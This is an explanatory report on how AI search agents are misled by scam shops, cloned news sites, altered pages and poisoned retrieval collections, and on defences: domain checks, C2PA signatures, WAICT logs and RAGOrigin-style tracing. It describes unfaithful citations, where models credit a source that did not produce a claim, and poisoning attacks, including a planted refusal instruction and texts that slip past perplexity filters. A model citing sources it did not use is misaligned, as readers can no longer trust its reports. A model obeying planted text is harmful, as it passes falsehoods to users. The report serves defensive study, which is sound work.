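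The reports all come from one company, Ask Silver, which checks suspicious websites for consumers and found the shops in ChatGPT's results. The Guardian reported the company's findings on 7 June, and TechSpot relied on the Guardian two days later. National Trading Standards, a British consumer protection body, also used Ask Silver's data in its announcement *‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers*. The announcement claims that the sites received hundreds of visitors a day through AI recommendations, but doesn't explain how this was measured.

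*I used ChatGPT to shop online*, a Tom's Guide article, provides some separate confirmation. It describes a swimwear order placed on what looked like a well-known brand's official site. The order never arrived, and the real company said the shop was fake. OpenAI told Tom's Guide that it knew of "a small number of potentially deceptive sites" in shopping results and had taken action against them. OpenAI has no reason to invent the problem, though it has an interest in making the number sound small.

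ChatGPT may have found the imitation shops in a live search. Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026, and another retailer, Next, absorbed it. An Ask Silver employee told the Guardian that the brand no longer had an official website but that customers were probably still looking for one. The imitations therefore had much less competition in the results. This explanation is simpler than the one from National Trading Standards, which suggests that criminals "poisoned" the model by placing documents in its training data. National Trading Standards cites research showing that a small number of documents can plant a hidden weakness in a model, but presents no evidence that this happened here.

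The remedy depends on where the false shops came from. OpenAI might have to retrain the model if they were in the training data, but if they came from a search, checking each site before recommending it would help immediately.

### Doppelganger's false newspapers

In September 2022, EU DisinfoLab, a research group in Brussels, and Qurium, a Swedish foundation that protects news sites, exposed a Russian campaign they named Doppelganger. Its operators had cloned the websites of at least 17 news organisations, including Bild, Der Spiegel and the Guardian, and used the clones to publish false articles, mostly about the war in Ukraine. The campaign continued, and the US Justice Department seized 32 of its domains in September 2024.

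The clones copied each newspaper's logo, layout and typefaces. One used Der Spiegel's name with .ltd instead of .de. Links on the cloned pages often led to the real newspaper's site, so a reader who followed them would find nothing wrong. Some pages opened only for visitors from the target country, so an agent in a foreign data centre might not have been able to check them.

Near-duplicate detection would not have caught the false articles because they were new, and Der Spiegel's archive would contain nothing similar to compare them with. An agent could search the publisher's own site for the headline, and should be suspicious if it finds nothing. Publishers do delete articles, but a deleted article has often left archived snapshots under the publisher's real address or mentions in other media.

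Text extraction removes a page's layout, which partly helps the agent. The copied logo and typefaces, which did the most to convince human readers, never reach a model that reads only plain text. But the title still contains "Der Spiegel", so the model may attribute the article to the real publication unless it also checks the web address.

### Checking a domain

A cloned site can have a valid HTTPS certificate because its operator controls its domain. An agent needs evidence about who that operator is, and four checks provide some.

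The first is the registration date, which many domain registries publish. A newspaper founded in 1947 is unlikely to have moved to a new web address last week. *Essential tips to stay safe when shopping online* (2019), a guide from the British consumer group Which?, similarly says that a major retailer is very unlikely to have created its Facebook profile three days ago. But honest organisations register new domains for campaigns and events, and a scammer can buy an old one. Some national registries don't publish the date.

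Certificate logs are public lists of the certificates that authorities have issued. They show roughly when a domain first went into use. The agent should look for the earliest certificate, because sites replace theirs every few months. A log entry doesn't show whether the domain's owner is honest. Anyone can search the logs for a brand's name to find imitations, but one certificate can cover every address under a domain without listing them, so the search can miss a brand name placed at the front of an address.

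Spelling checks count the letters that differ between a domain and the real one, and look for characters from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "а" in place of a Latin one. National Trading Standards lists five clones, and only one has a misspelled name, "duneilmuk". The other four spell Russell & Bromley's name correctly and add hyphens or words, as in "russellandbromleylondon". The Spiegel clone changed only the domain's ending. A check for misspellings would miss the last five, and a stricter one would flag real companies that own several versions of their name.

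The last check is whether the real organisation links to the site. A link from the site to the organisation proves nothing, as Doppelganger shows. The check works only if the agent has reached the real organisation without relying on the site in question. It can fail if an intruder has changed the official site or if the company forgot to link to a genuine new one. Russell & Bromley no longer had a site that could link to anything, so an agent would have had to look for a statement from Next.

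The checks can disagree. Suppose that the Port Ansel Herald, an invented newspaper, has used the same domain since 2003. An agent finds three other sites with the Herald's name and design:

| Check | Clone with the Herald's name and a new ending | The Herald's own new election site | Clone on a 12-year-old domain that a scammer bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration date | Suspicious | Suspicious, wrongly | Normal, wrongly |
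| First certificate | Suspicious | Suspicious, wrongly | Normal, wrongly |
| Spelling | Normal, wrongly | Normal | Normal, wrongly |
| Link from the Herald's main site | None | Present | None |

The first two checks both measure age, so they give the same result on every site, and an agent shouldn't count them as two pieces of evidence. Only the link from the Herald distinguishes its election site from the clones.

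Investigators can sometimes connect one clone to others. Which? reported in November 2026 that an advertisement for a fake Marks & Spencer site had exposed a network of scam shops (Ramsey, 2026, *Beware sneaky copycat shopping websites*). An agent answering one question will rarely have time to trace these connections, but a search company could do it once and remove the whole group.

When the checks show that a site is a clone, the answer should attribute the article to the clone, as in "A site imitating Der Spiegel claims". Crediting the newspaper with a warning, as in "Der Spiegel reports, on a site that may not be genuine", still gives its authority to somebody else's article. If the evidence is incomplete, the agent can describe what it found: "A page with the Port Ansel Herald's name and design reports that the ferry will close. The Herald's main site doesn't link to this page or carry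 the story, so the Herald may not have published it."

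## Signed text and logged web pages

If Ilse Warrender had digitally signed "Keep the Ferry" in March 2024, an agent could have detected the false paragraph without finding an older copy. Two industry projects could make similar checks possible on the web. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft, publishes a standard for attaching signed records to files, and in January 2026 it added a way to embed these records in plain text. Web Application Integrity, Consistency and Transparency (WAICT) is a proposed browser system in which a site commits its files to a public log. C2PA was designed mainly for photographs and WAICT mainly for application code, so both fit ordinary articles imperfectly.

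### Hashes and signatures

The hashes used to check pages and snapshots are fixed-length codes that a hash function computes from files of any length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters. Changing a single letter gives a completely different hash. For example, the hash of "Hello world" begins with 64ec88ca, and the hash of "hello world" begins with b94d27b9. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash, so an intruder can't keep adjusting a false paragraph until the altered essay's hash matches the original.

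A hash doesn't show who created it. An intruder who replaces a paragraph can also replace a hash printed beside it. A digital signature solves this with a pair of related keys. The signer signs with a secret private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

In RSA, one of the methods C2PA allows, the keys are numbers. Suppose that Warrender's public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the essay's hash is 4. Warrender calculates

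signature = 4⁷ mod 33 = 16

where "mod 33" means the remainder after dividing by 33. A reader calculates 16³ mod 33, gets 4, and sees that it matches the essay's hash. If the intruder's version has a hash of 5, it doesn't match, and the intruder needs the private key to make a new signature. With numbers this small, anyone could work out the private key by splitting 33 into 3 × 11. Real keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which nobody has publicly managed to split.

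The reader also has to know that the public key is Warrender's. A certificate from an authority links the key to a name, as with HTTPS.

### What a C2PA manifest contains

A C2PA manifest, also known as a Content Credential, is a signed list of statements about a file. The specification from C2PA (2026) describes how software makes one:

1. The software writes the statements, called assertions. They can cover how someone created the file and what edits followed. One of them contains a hash of the content.
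2. It refers to all the assertions in a single record, the claim.
3. It signs the claim with the signer's private key and includes the certificate.
4. It usually asks a time-stamping authority for a second signature. As with timestamps on archived copies, this shows only that the signed data existed by a certain time.
5. It puts the finished manifest into the file, or stores it elsewhere and adds a link.

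The content hash can't cover the manifest, because the manifest doesn't exist yet when the software calculates the hash. The software leaves out a range of bytes and records its start and length. Under the specification, these exclusions may contain only the manifest and metadata, such as an unverified user name. An agent should therefore check that an author's name comes from the signed part of the file before relying on it.

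The signer may not be the author, either. C2PA's own list of trusted authorities covers certificates issued to hardware and software, such as a camera or an editing program. According to Quinn (2025), version 2.0 of the standard, from January 2024, changed how it treats personal and organisational identity. A separate specification from the Creator Assertions Working Group now covers naming creators. A valid manifest on a newspaper article might therefore identify the newspaper or its software without confirming the byline.

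### The methods for text

Version 2.3 of the standard, dated 5 January 2026, has one embedding method for text, which uses invisible characters. Version 2.4, which followed in April, has three, according to the documentation of a software library from Encypher, a company that helped write the text specification and sells signing services. *How to Hack Time, With C2PA* (Buchanan, 2026) linked to version 2.4 in October.

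| Kind of text | Where the manifest goes | What the hash covers |
|---|---|---|
| HTML page | In the page's head, a part browsers don't display, or in a separate file that the head links to | The page's code, except an embedded manifest |
| Structured text, such as source code, XML or Markdown | In a marked block inside a comment or the settings at the top of the file | The file's exact bytes, except the block |
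| Plain text | In invisible characters after the last word | The visible text, after standardising its characters |

The block in structured text can contain either the manifest or its web address. *c2pa-structured-text*, the documentation of another library, lists the comment style for each format, including the one Markdown shares with HTML.

The plain-text method uses variation selectors, characters that normally set which of two forms the preceding character takes. Unicode, the standard for digital text, has 256 of these, and a byte has 256 possible values, so each selector can represent one byte of the manifest. A 5,000-byte manifest adds 5,000 invisible characters, about as many as the visible characters in a 900-word essay. Before hashing, software removes the selectors and standardises letters such as "é", which a computer can store as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent.

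This method is meant to let a manifest survive copying and pasting, and Encypher states that it does. But according to *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a library for this method, the specification allows it only where no other method is feasible. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a discussion paper for the committee that maintains Unicode, Constable and Hadley (2026) object that the method breaks Unicode's rules for variation selectors, though they concede that it is unlikely to disrupt searching or the display of text.

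### Checking a signed essay

Suppose Warrender signs the essay's HTML page. A checking program looks for the manifest, examines the certificate, and verifies the signature and the assertions. It then hashes the page, except for the excluded range, and compares the result with the hash in the manifest.

| State of the page | Result | What an agent can report |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Everything matches | "The essay is unchanged since Ilse Warrender signed it" |
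| "Keep" changed to "stop" in one sentence | The signature is valid, but the content hash doesn't match | "The page has changed since Ilse Warrender signed it" |
| Manifest removed | There is nothing to check | "The page credits Ilse Warrender and has no signature" |

In the second case, the signature is still valid because the intruder changed the essay but not the manifest. As with any hash check, an honest correction would give the same result if Warrender forgot to sign again.

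In the third case, the agent learns nothing from the missing manifest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a manifest as evidence when present and "silent when absent". *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) calls it trivial to detach a manifest from its content, and ordinary software often does so by accident. Most legitimate pages never had a manifest.

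How much a missing manifest matters depends on how many honest publishers use them. Suppose that intruders have altered 1% of pages and that none of the altered pages has a valid manifest. The chance that an unsigned page is an altered one is

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × share of honest pages without a signature)

If 1% of pages are tampered with and none of those has a valid signature, the chance that an unsigned page was tampered with depends on how many honest pages are signed. When publishers sign one honest page in a thousand, the chance is 1.001%, so an agent learns almost nothing from a missing signature. When they sign 95%, the chance rises to about 17%. Similarly, if the Port Ansel Herald has signed every article for three years, an unsigned one deserves a closer look. The agent can also search for the signed manifest in a manifest repository, a separate store that some publishers may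 use and that C2PA recommends for formats that can't hold a manifest.

A valid signature can show that a text is unchanged, but not that it is accurate. Warrender's signature would cover the whole essay, including the wrong date for the ferry's first sailing and the harbour master's words. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) makes the same distinction for pictures, where a signature can show that a statement is unchanged but not that the scene is real.

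An agent must also check who signed the text. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking (2026)* describes attackers who remove a manifest and attach one of their own. An intruder could do this to Warrender's essay with a certificate in another name. A program that reported only that the signature was valid would miss the substitution, but comparing the signer with the byline would reveal it.

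### Signatures on ordinary web pages

A photograph is usually a finished file, but the parts of a web page around the article keep changing. If the Herald adds a link to its menu, the code of every page with that menu changes, and so does each page's hash. The hash also changes when a server inserts a new advertisement or a reader's comment into the HTML. The Herald can't leave the comment section out of the hash, because the specification restricts what software may exclude.

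Many sites have the browser load advertisements and comments after the page arrives. The signature on the original HTML stays valid, but it doesn't cover this added content. An agent that reads the displayed page could see a stranger's comment on a page signed by the Herald and wrongly assume that the signature covers the comment.

Text extraction usually drops the page's head and HTML comments, where the manifest or its link would be. Even if the manifest were kept, the extracted text wouldn't match a hash of the HTML. The fetch tool therefore has to check the signature before extraction and pass the result to the model.

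Invisible characters avoid some of these problems but are easy to lose. Software that cleans text may delete them as junk or because attackers can hide instructions in them. The characters that hold the manifest also come after the last word, so someone who copies only an earlier paragraph leaves them behind. Copying only the last paragraph may include the manifest, but the hash won't match because it covers the whole text. A missing or failed signature on a quotation is therefore not good evidence that someone altered it.

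A publisher could avoid much of this by offering each article as a separate signed Markdown file, without menus, advertisements or comments. Some sites already prepare Markdown for AI systems. An agent could check the file's signature before reading it, and people could open the same file.

### When the intruder can sign

Signing by hand is impractical for a newspaper that updates stories all day, so the publishing software would probably do it. *Drupal and C2PA* (Pagano, 2026) describes such a setup for images on sites that run Drupal, a common publishing program. One add-on reads an uploaded image's manifest, another records the editor's statement about the use of AI, and a third signs the published copies with that statement included.

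If a site treated articles in the same way, an intruder with an editor's password could replace a paragraph and save the page, and the server would sign the false version. The signature would correctly identify the site, just as HTTPS does, but it would not be evidence of who wrote the text. An agent might notice that an essay from 2024 has a signature from March 2026, but an honest correction made that month would have the same effect.

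Warrender could prevent this by keeping the private key on a home computer and signing there. The intruder could then remove the signature but not make a new one in Warrender's name. This takes more effort, and Warrender would have to sign the essay again after every correction.

When someone steals a key, the authority can revoke its certificate, but this helps only if programs that verify signatures check for revocations. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found that C2PA makes this check optional. In one example, the photographer Adam Horshack used a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one program still reported the signature as valid, another reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation.

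The team, from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, the forensics company Hacker Factor and the US National Security Agency, studied versions 2.2 to 2.4. They found other faults that would affect text:

- Someone can replace a manifest's timestamp without detection, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. An agent therefore can't rely on the timestamp alone to show that a signature predates a break-in.
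- Checking programs can disagree about the same file, even when C2PA has certified them. According to the researchers, certification relies largely on what companies report about themselves.
- Signatures can stop validating. An image from an Arizona government trial passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. Expired certificates are part of the reason. A failed check on an old article may therefore have nothing to do with tampering.

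According to the specification, a trusted timestamp lets programs validate a signature indefinitely, so the Arizona result may reflect how people used the standard as well as how C2PA designed it. The Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 incorporate some of the team's suggestions. The researchers write that version 2.4 addresses none of their remaining concerns, and they advise against relying on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence yet.

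A manifest may exclude some bytes, and Buchanan exploited this in a demonstration, producing a picture of winning lottery numbers with a valid timestamp from hours before the draw.

### How WAICT uses a public log

A C2PA signature covers a single file, so it can't reveal whether the server sends other people a different one. WAICT addresses this problem. Its designers want to protect encrypted messaging sites, where a dishonest server could send one person a script that steals their messages and send everyone else the normal script.

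*WAIT* (2021) similarly proposed that developers log each release before users receive it. In 2022, Meta released Code Verify, a browser extension that compares the code of WhatsApp's website with a list of hashes and checks that list with Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Such checks add little delay. *Accountable Javascript Code Delivery* (2022) measured 204 milliseconds for WhatsApp's page without checks, 220 with Code Verify, and 244 with the study's own, more thorough system.

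WAICT would build the checks into browsers and open them to any site. Rosenberg, in *Improving the trustworthiness of Javascript on the Web*, a post on Cloudflare's blog, explains the design:

1. A site makes an integrity manifest, a list of the hashes of its files. Unlike a C2PA manifest, it doesn't have to identify who made the files.
2. The site hashes the list, so that one short code represents every file on it.
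3. The site sends this code to a transparency service, which adds it to the site's log. The service also arranges the logs of all participating sites in a tree, sorted by domain name, and calculates a single hash for the whole tree.
4. Independent organisations called witnesses check that the service has only added to each log, then sign the tree's hash.
5. When someone opens the site, the browser receives the integrity manifest, the witnesses' signatures and a proof that the manifest is the newest entry in the site's log. It refuses to run any script whose hash is not on the list.

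Each log is a hash chain. If a site has published manifests m₁, m₂ and m₃, the service calculates

h₁ = H(m₁), h₂ = H(h₁, m₂), h₃ = H(h₂, m₃)

where H is the hash function. Suppose the second manifest included a malicious script and the site wants to remove it from the record. Changing m₂ changes h₂ and therefore h₃. The witnesses have kept the old h₃, so they would refuse to sign the new version.

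### Catching a server that sends two versions

The hotel in the earlier example told people they could cancel up to two days before arrival, but told AI visitors they could cancel up to two hours before. If the terms were in a script and the server sent each kind of visitor a different one, a browser under WAICT would reject either script unless its hash was in the log. To have both accepted, the hotel would have to list both for the same address or publish two integrity manifests, and either choice would leave a public record.

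An auditor could then get both scripts from the asset host, a store that returns a file when given its hash, and compare their cancellation terms. The log wouldn't show which visitors received which script. But an agent that had kept its copy could prove that the hotel had published it, so the hotel couldn't dismiss the agent's quotation as invented. The asset host can't substitute another file, because the hash wouldn't match, but it can withhold the file.

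This works only if there are few enough versions for auditors to examine. Rosenberg thinks they could examine eight versions that are valid at the same time, but not 100,000. WAICT limits which versions a site can serve by letting witnesses' signatures expire, perhaps after a week, so that a site can't keep using ten years of old versions. It doesn't guarantee that everyone gets the same version at a given moment.

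A dishonest site might stop taking part. To prevent this, browsers would carry a list of participating sites and require a proof from each. A site that leaves would get a dated marker in the tree, and browsers could require a 24-hour wait before accepting its departure. A missing proof would therefore be a warning sign, unlike a missing C2PA manifest.

A public log lets people discover a malicious file, but it doesn't stop a browser from running one that is in the log. Rosenberg, Alkotob and colleagues describe the goal as "Detection, not prevention!" on a slide from their joint talk *Improving the Trustworthiness of Javascript on the Web*, which has the same title as the blog post.

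WEBCAT, a system from the Freedom of the Press Foundation, focuses on prevention. A site announces which developers must sign its code, and a browser add-on checks their signatures and blocks code that fails. In Rosenberg's example, Alice runs a copy of the document editor CryptPad for Bob, who wants to verify that the code matches what CryptPad's developers wrote. WAICT can't verify this by itself, but its integrity manifest can include the developers' identities, so the two systems can work together.

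In May 2026, Mozilla's *Trustworthy JavaScript for the Open Web* announced an early prototype of WAICT in Firefox Nightly, the browser's test version. Users have to turn it on in the settings, and Mozilla describes it as "not a finished solution". Cloudflare, Meta and the Freedom of the Press Foundation are partners in the project. An agent that fetches pages with a simple download program would get no protection until that program made the same checks as Firefox.

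### Why articles fit the log only in part

A newspaper's site may change every few minutes and differ between visitors, whereas an application's code may change once a week and can be identical for every user.

If a page is a fixed file, the site can include it in the integrity manifest, as Rosenberg's example does with a home page. But each correction then needs a new manifest and a new log entry, and a breaking story might have to wait because the transparency service collects updates from many sites before requesting the witnesses' signatures. The list could also become very long. For 100,000 articles, the hashes alone would take up 6.4 million characters, and a browser would need the list to check a single article.

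Other sites build a page when a visitor requests it, and include the visitor's name or local weather. They can't log the hash in advance because the page doesn't exist yet. On sites where a script fetches the article as data, the log may cover only the script. An intruder could then change Warrender's sixth paragraph in the database, and every logged file would still pass the browser's check.

When the log does cover an article, it can date a change more reliably than archives can, because it records every version and not just those that a crawler happened to save. It still wouldn't show who made the change. The results of four events on Warrender's site show how the systems differ, assuming the essay is a fixed file in the log:

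| Event | Warrender signs at home | The server signs automatically | The site uses WAICT |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder changes a paragraph in the publishing software | The check fails | The check succeeds | The false version enters the log if the software updates it |
| A gateway's operator changes a paragraph on its way to the reader | The check fails | The check fails | The browser can reject the page |
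| The server sends AI visitors another text | The check fails for that text | The check succeeds for both texts | Both texts must be in the log |
| Warrender publishes a wrong date | The check succeeds | The check succeeds | The wrong date enters the log |

A site could combine the approaches by logging signed articles. *AMP (2020)*, an earlier design for authenticating media, allowed a public ledger to countersign a publisher's manifest. An author whose key was stolen could then search the ledger for articles they never wrote.

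### Adoption

C2PA (2026) announced in February that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of Content Credentials. This figure covers organisations across all kinds of media, so it doesn't show how many publishers sign articles. Most of the well-documented examples involve pictures or video. Leica sold the first consumer camera with Content Credentials in October 2023, YouTube introduced a "captured with a camera" label a year later, and Quinn describes a BBC trial with a Sony video camera. In October 2026, Government Communications' *Content Credentials* announced a British government trial. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) defines media as images, audio or video, which excludes text.

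European law may encourage more signing of text. The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable way, and Constable and Hadley suggest that this requirement could be the reason for the plain-text method. But a manifest added for that purpose would show that an AI system produced the text, not whether Warrender wrote a paragraph.

Supporters argue that signatures are useful even if most files lack them, because honest publishers can prove what is theirs. *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義* (小寺, 2026), a Japanese report on a meeting of broadcasters in Tokyo, describes a shift from using C2PA to spot fakes towards using it to prove that footage is genuine. This aim is more realistic, and it would suit a newspaper whose site somebody has cloned, because the clone's operator couldn't sign as the newspaper.

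The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* presents C2PA's certification programme as a way to make products behave consistently. The programme hasn't achieved this yet, since Golaszewski and colleagues found certified products that give contradictory results. C2PA (2025) notes that it writes the specifications but doesn't determine how companies implement them. That distinction is fair, but a reader who gets opposite results from two products can't easily tell which is right.

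Privacy is another objection. In an August 2026 Techdirt article, Masnick repeats a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS in which a filmmaker gives her name and email address when she installs C2PA-enabled software. She later sends footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously, but the file's metadata could identify her. An anonymous writer would face the same risk. Signing therefore has to remain optional, and agents shouldn't treat an unsigned text as suspicious just because its author could have signed it.

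It is unclear whether any AI search system checks these signals. The result and citation fields that Anthropic and OpenAI document for their search tools don't include a signer or the outcome of a signature check, so they wouldn't show a model that a signature is valid. A company could change this before most publishers sign their text. Its fetch tool would need to check the original file and give the model the signer's name, the signing time and the exact text the signature covers.

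## Tracing a wrong answer to the document that caused it

The document that an answer cites is not always the one that produced it. Suppose a parent asks a search agent what children pay on the Port Ansel ferry, and the agent retrieves three documents:

1. The harbour office's fares page gives the adult fare and states that children pay half.
2. A travel guide, which an intruder has altered, claims that children travel free.
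3. Ilse Warrender's essay mentions that schoolchildren use the ferry in winter.

The agent answers that children travel free and cites the harbour office. A parent who opens the citation will see that it doesn't support the answer, but won't learn where the mistake came from. This differs from crediting a copied article to the wrong publisher, because the cited page never contained the claim. If the agent's operator blamed the harbour office and blocked its page, the agent would lose its best source and still have access to the false fare.

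One way to find the cause is to remove each document in turn and ask the question again. Without either the fares page or the essay, the agent still answers that children travel free. Without the travel guide, it answers that they pay half, so the guide caused the error. The test fails if two documents contain the same false claim, because removing one leaves the other.

### Whether citations reflect the text a model used

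van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, call a citation correct if the source supports the claim, and faithful if the model used the source to produce the claim. A model that remembers a fact from training and then cites a document that happens to agree has made a correct but unfaithful citation.

They studied how Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model, decides whether to cite. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other. The decision depended heavily on whether the document and the question named the same thing, such as Uganda. The model's internal representation of the answer mattered less than they had expected. A model that cites this way could easily credit the harbour office, whose page names the ferry, for a claim from the travel guide. But the evidence comes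 mainly from short factual questions put to one small model.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested citations by changing the documents. A model answered questions using five passages and cited one passage per sentence. The researchers then added four words from its answer to the end of a passage it hadn't cited, and asked again. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, although the Ledger article was still available.

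The citation moved in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a set based on web pages. Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on the Wikipedia questions, but pooling the three sets gives 145 of 1,123, or about one in eight. These figures measure how often a citation moves after somebody edits a passage, not how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. The edited passage contains the answer's words, so a model that cites it may just be following its instruction to answer from the passages.

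They also tested three search agents that developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original, and one did slightly worse on the web questions. The test had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about seven percentage points, so it could have missed smaller ones. The agents also couldn't run their own searches during the test.

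In a deep-research system, a claim may pass through several agents before it reaches the report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced citation errors in three such systems to the agent that introduced them. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the orchestrator, which assembles the report, introduced 84.7% of the errors in final reports. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were claims that its input didn't support, and the rest were citation mistakes. These percentages are approximate, because the study's automatic judge matched human verdicts on only 76% of 50 test sentences. Still, an investigator who compared only the web pages with the final report could easily blame a page for an error that an agent introduced later.

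### How RAGOrigin finds the responsible texts

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, start from a known wrong answer and look for the texts behind it. Their system, RAGOrigin, searches a stored collection, such as a company's database, to which an attacker has added false texts. This kind of attack is known as poisoning. In their example, a RAG system answers that Tim Cook is the CEO of OpenAI. RAGOrigin takes the question and the wrong answer and works as follows:

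1. It ranks every text in the collection by its similarity to the question.
2. It divides the ranked texts into batches of five, the number that the RAG system normally reads. It gives the first batch to the language model with the question, then the next, and a second model judges whether each result matches the wrong answer.
3. It stops when exactly half of the batches tested have produced the wrong answer. If the first two batches produce it and the next two don't, RAGOrigin stops with 20 candidate texts.
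4. It gives each candidate a responsibility score.
5. A clustering algorithm, k-means, divides the candidates into two groups by score. RAGOrigin labels the higher-scoring group as poisoned.

The stopping rule ensures that the candidates include some innocent texts. When the team used only the five retrieved texts as candidates, RAGOrigin missed up to 80% of the poisoned texts, depending on the attack. A likely reason is that all five were often poisoned, and k-means still had to divide them into two groups.

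The responsibility score combines three measurements. For a text u, a question q and a wrong answer r, they are

ES(u) = similarity between the embeddings of q and u

SC(u) = average log probability of the tokens in q, given u

GC(u) = average log probability of the tokens in r, given u and q

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. The first two measurements show how closely the text fits the question, and the third shows how strongly it leads to the wrong answer. A separate small model calculates the probabilities, so the method works even when the RAG system's own model is closed.

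The measurements use different scales, so RAGOrigin subtracts each one's mean across the candidates and divides by its standard deviation. The responsibility score is the average of the three results:

RS(u) = (ES′ + SC′ + GC′) ÷ 3

In the ferry example, suppose that the average log probability of "children travel free" is −1 given the travel guide and −4 given either of the other documents. The mean is −3 and the standard deviation is about 1.4, so the guide's standardised value is 2 ÷ 1.4, or about 1.4. With invented values for the other measurements, the scores could be:

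| Document | ES′ | SC′ | GC′ | Responsibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour office's fares page | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| Altered travel guide | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Warrender's essay | −1.2 | −1.2 | −0.7 | −1.0 |

K-means would put the travel guide in one group and the other two documents in the other.

### Results against nine attacks

The main tests used five public question-answering datasets: Natural Questions, HotpotQA, MS-MARCO, BoolQ and SQuAD. Their collections contain between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts. Zhang and colleagues ran nine published attacks, each of which added five poisoned texts per question. Five attacks promoted a specific false answer, and four made the system refuse to answer. For each attack and dataset, the team traced 100 wrong answers. The ranges below cover the nine attacks on Natural Questions:

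| Method | What it flags | Accuracy | Innocent texts flagged | Poisoned texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGOrigin | Texts with high responsibility scores | 98–100% | 0–3% | 0% |
| RAGForensics | Texts that a language model blames for the answer | 29–98% | 0–5% | 0–80% |
| RobustRAG | Texts that produce words from the wrong answer on their own | 63–100% | 0–47% | 0–29% |
| PFDNN | The group of texts closest in meaning to the wrong answer | 65–95% | 11–50% | 0–9% |
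| SELF-RAG | Texts that a trained model judges to support the wrong answer | 48–85% | 0–94% | 0–49% |
| Norm filter | Texts whose embeddings have an unusually large magnitude | 37–79% | 9–28% | 37–100% |
| Perplexity filter | Texts with unpredictable wording | 50–64% | 0% | 100% |

RAGOrigin performed similarly on the other four datasets. After the team removed the texts it had flagged, no attack succeeded more than 1% of the time. RAGOrigin also remained accurate when the team attached innocent text to the poisoned texts or altered them specifically to lower their scores.

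The perplexity filter's accuracy of 50–64% is misleading, because it found none of the poisoned texts. At least half of the candidates were not poisoned, so a filter that flagged nothing would have scored the same.

### Why perplexity filters miss fluent falsehoods

A text's perplexity is

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of its tokens)

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1 in 20, the text's perplexity is 20. If it gives every token in a garbled string a probability of 1 in 2,000, the string's perplexity is 2,000. A filter with a threshold between the two would flag only the garbled string. But "children travel free" is about as predictable as "children pay half", and the filter has no information about the real fares, so it fails here as it did on the planted Reddit comments.

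One poisoned text repeated a question about elephants and added an instruction for the model to refuse to answer. It was ordinary English, so the perplexity filter passed it. RAGForensics also missed it, because its language model classified the text as a restatement of the question and the refusal as a standard disclaimer.

The filter missed every poisoned text from two of the attacks on all five datasets. For three other attacks, it caught at least 99% of the poisoned texts on HotpotQA but none on Natural Questions. The team had set each threshold at the highest perplexity among 1,000 random clean texts, so one text with unusually high perplexity could raise the threshold enough to let almost anything through. This probably explains the total failure on Natural Questions. A lower threshold would catch more garbled text, but it would also flag more clean texts and still miss fluent falsehoods.

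### When nobody reports the error or the page has changed

RAGOrigin can't start until somebody reports a wrong answer, and people may never report a convincing one. An attacker could also report a correct answer as wrong so that the operator removes legitimate documents. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend that a person check the result.

Some wrong answers come from the model's training. To recognise these, the team asks the model the same question without any documents and checks whether it gives the same wrong answer. This check identified 97% of the errors in a test without poisoned texts. But it could wrongly rule out a false document that repeats a mistake the model already makes.

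A high responsibility score shows that a text influenced the answer, but not that anyone tampered with the text. If an agent gave the wrong year for the ferry's first sailing because of an honest mistake in Warrender's essay, the essay could score as highly as a poisoned text. The attackers in these tests wrote each poisoned text for a particular question, which raises two of the three measurements. A false paragraph inside a long essay fits the question less closely, so the low error rates may not apply to it.

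On the open web, an agent can't rank every page in a search engine's index, and the pages it read may have changed. The team tested a changed collection by adding ten relevant texts per question after the wrong answer. Error rates stayed at 3% or below, but the poisoned texts were still in the collection. If the intruder restores the travel guide before an investigator fetches it again, the new copy will contain the right fare and no sign of what caused the wrong answer.

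### Finding the responsible sentence

RAGOrigin flags whole texts, so an operator who acted on its result could discard eight genuine paragraphs of Warrender's essay along with the false one. Cui and Liu (2026) narrow the search in *Needle-in-RAG* with a system called RAGCharacter. It keeps a record of each answer, then hides parts of what the model read and runs the question again.

In the paper's example, a system retrieves three documents about the capital of Australia. The first correctly names Canberra, the second states that Sydney is not the capital, and the third claims that it is. The system answers "Sydney". A search for that word would flag both the second and third documents. RAGCharacter may first try hiding the word. If that doesn't work, it hides whole documents, then sentences, then shorter phrases. Hiding "Australia's capital is Sydney" in the third document has the strongest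 effect, so RAGCharacter keeps shortening that sentence to find the smallest part responsible.

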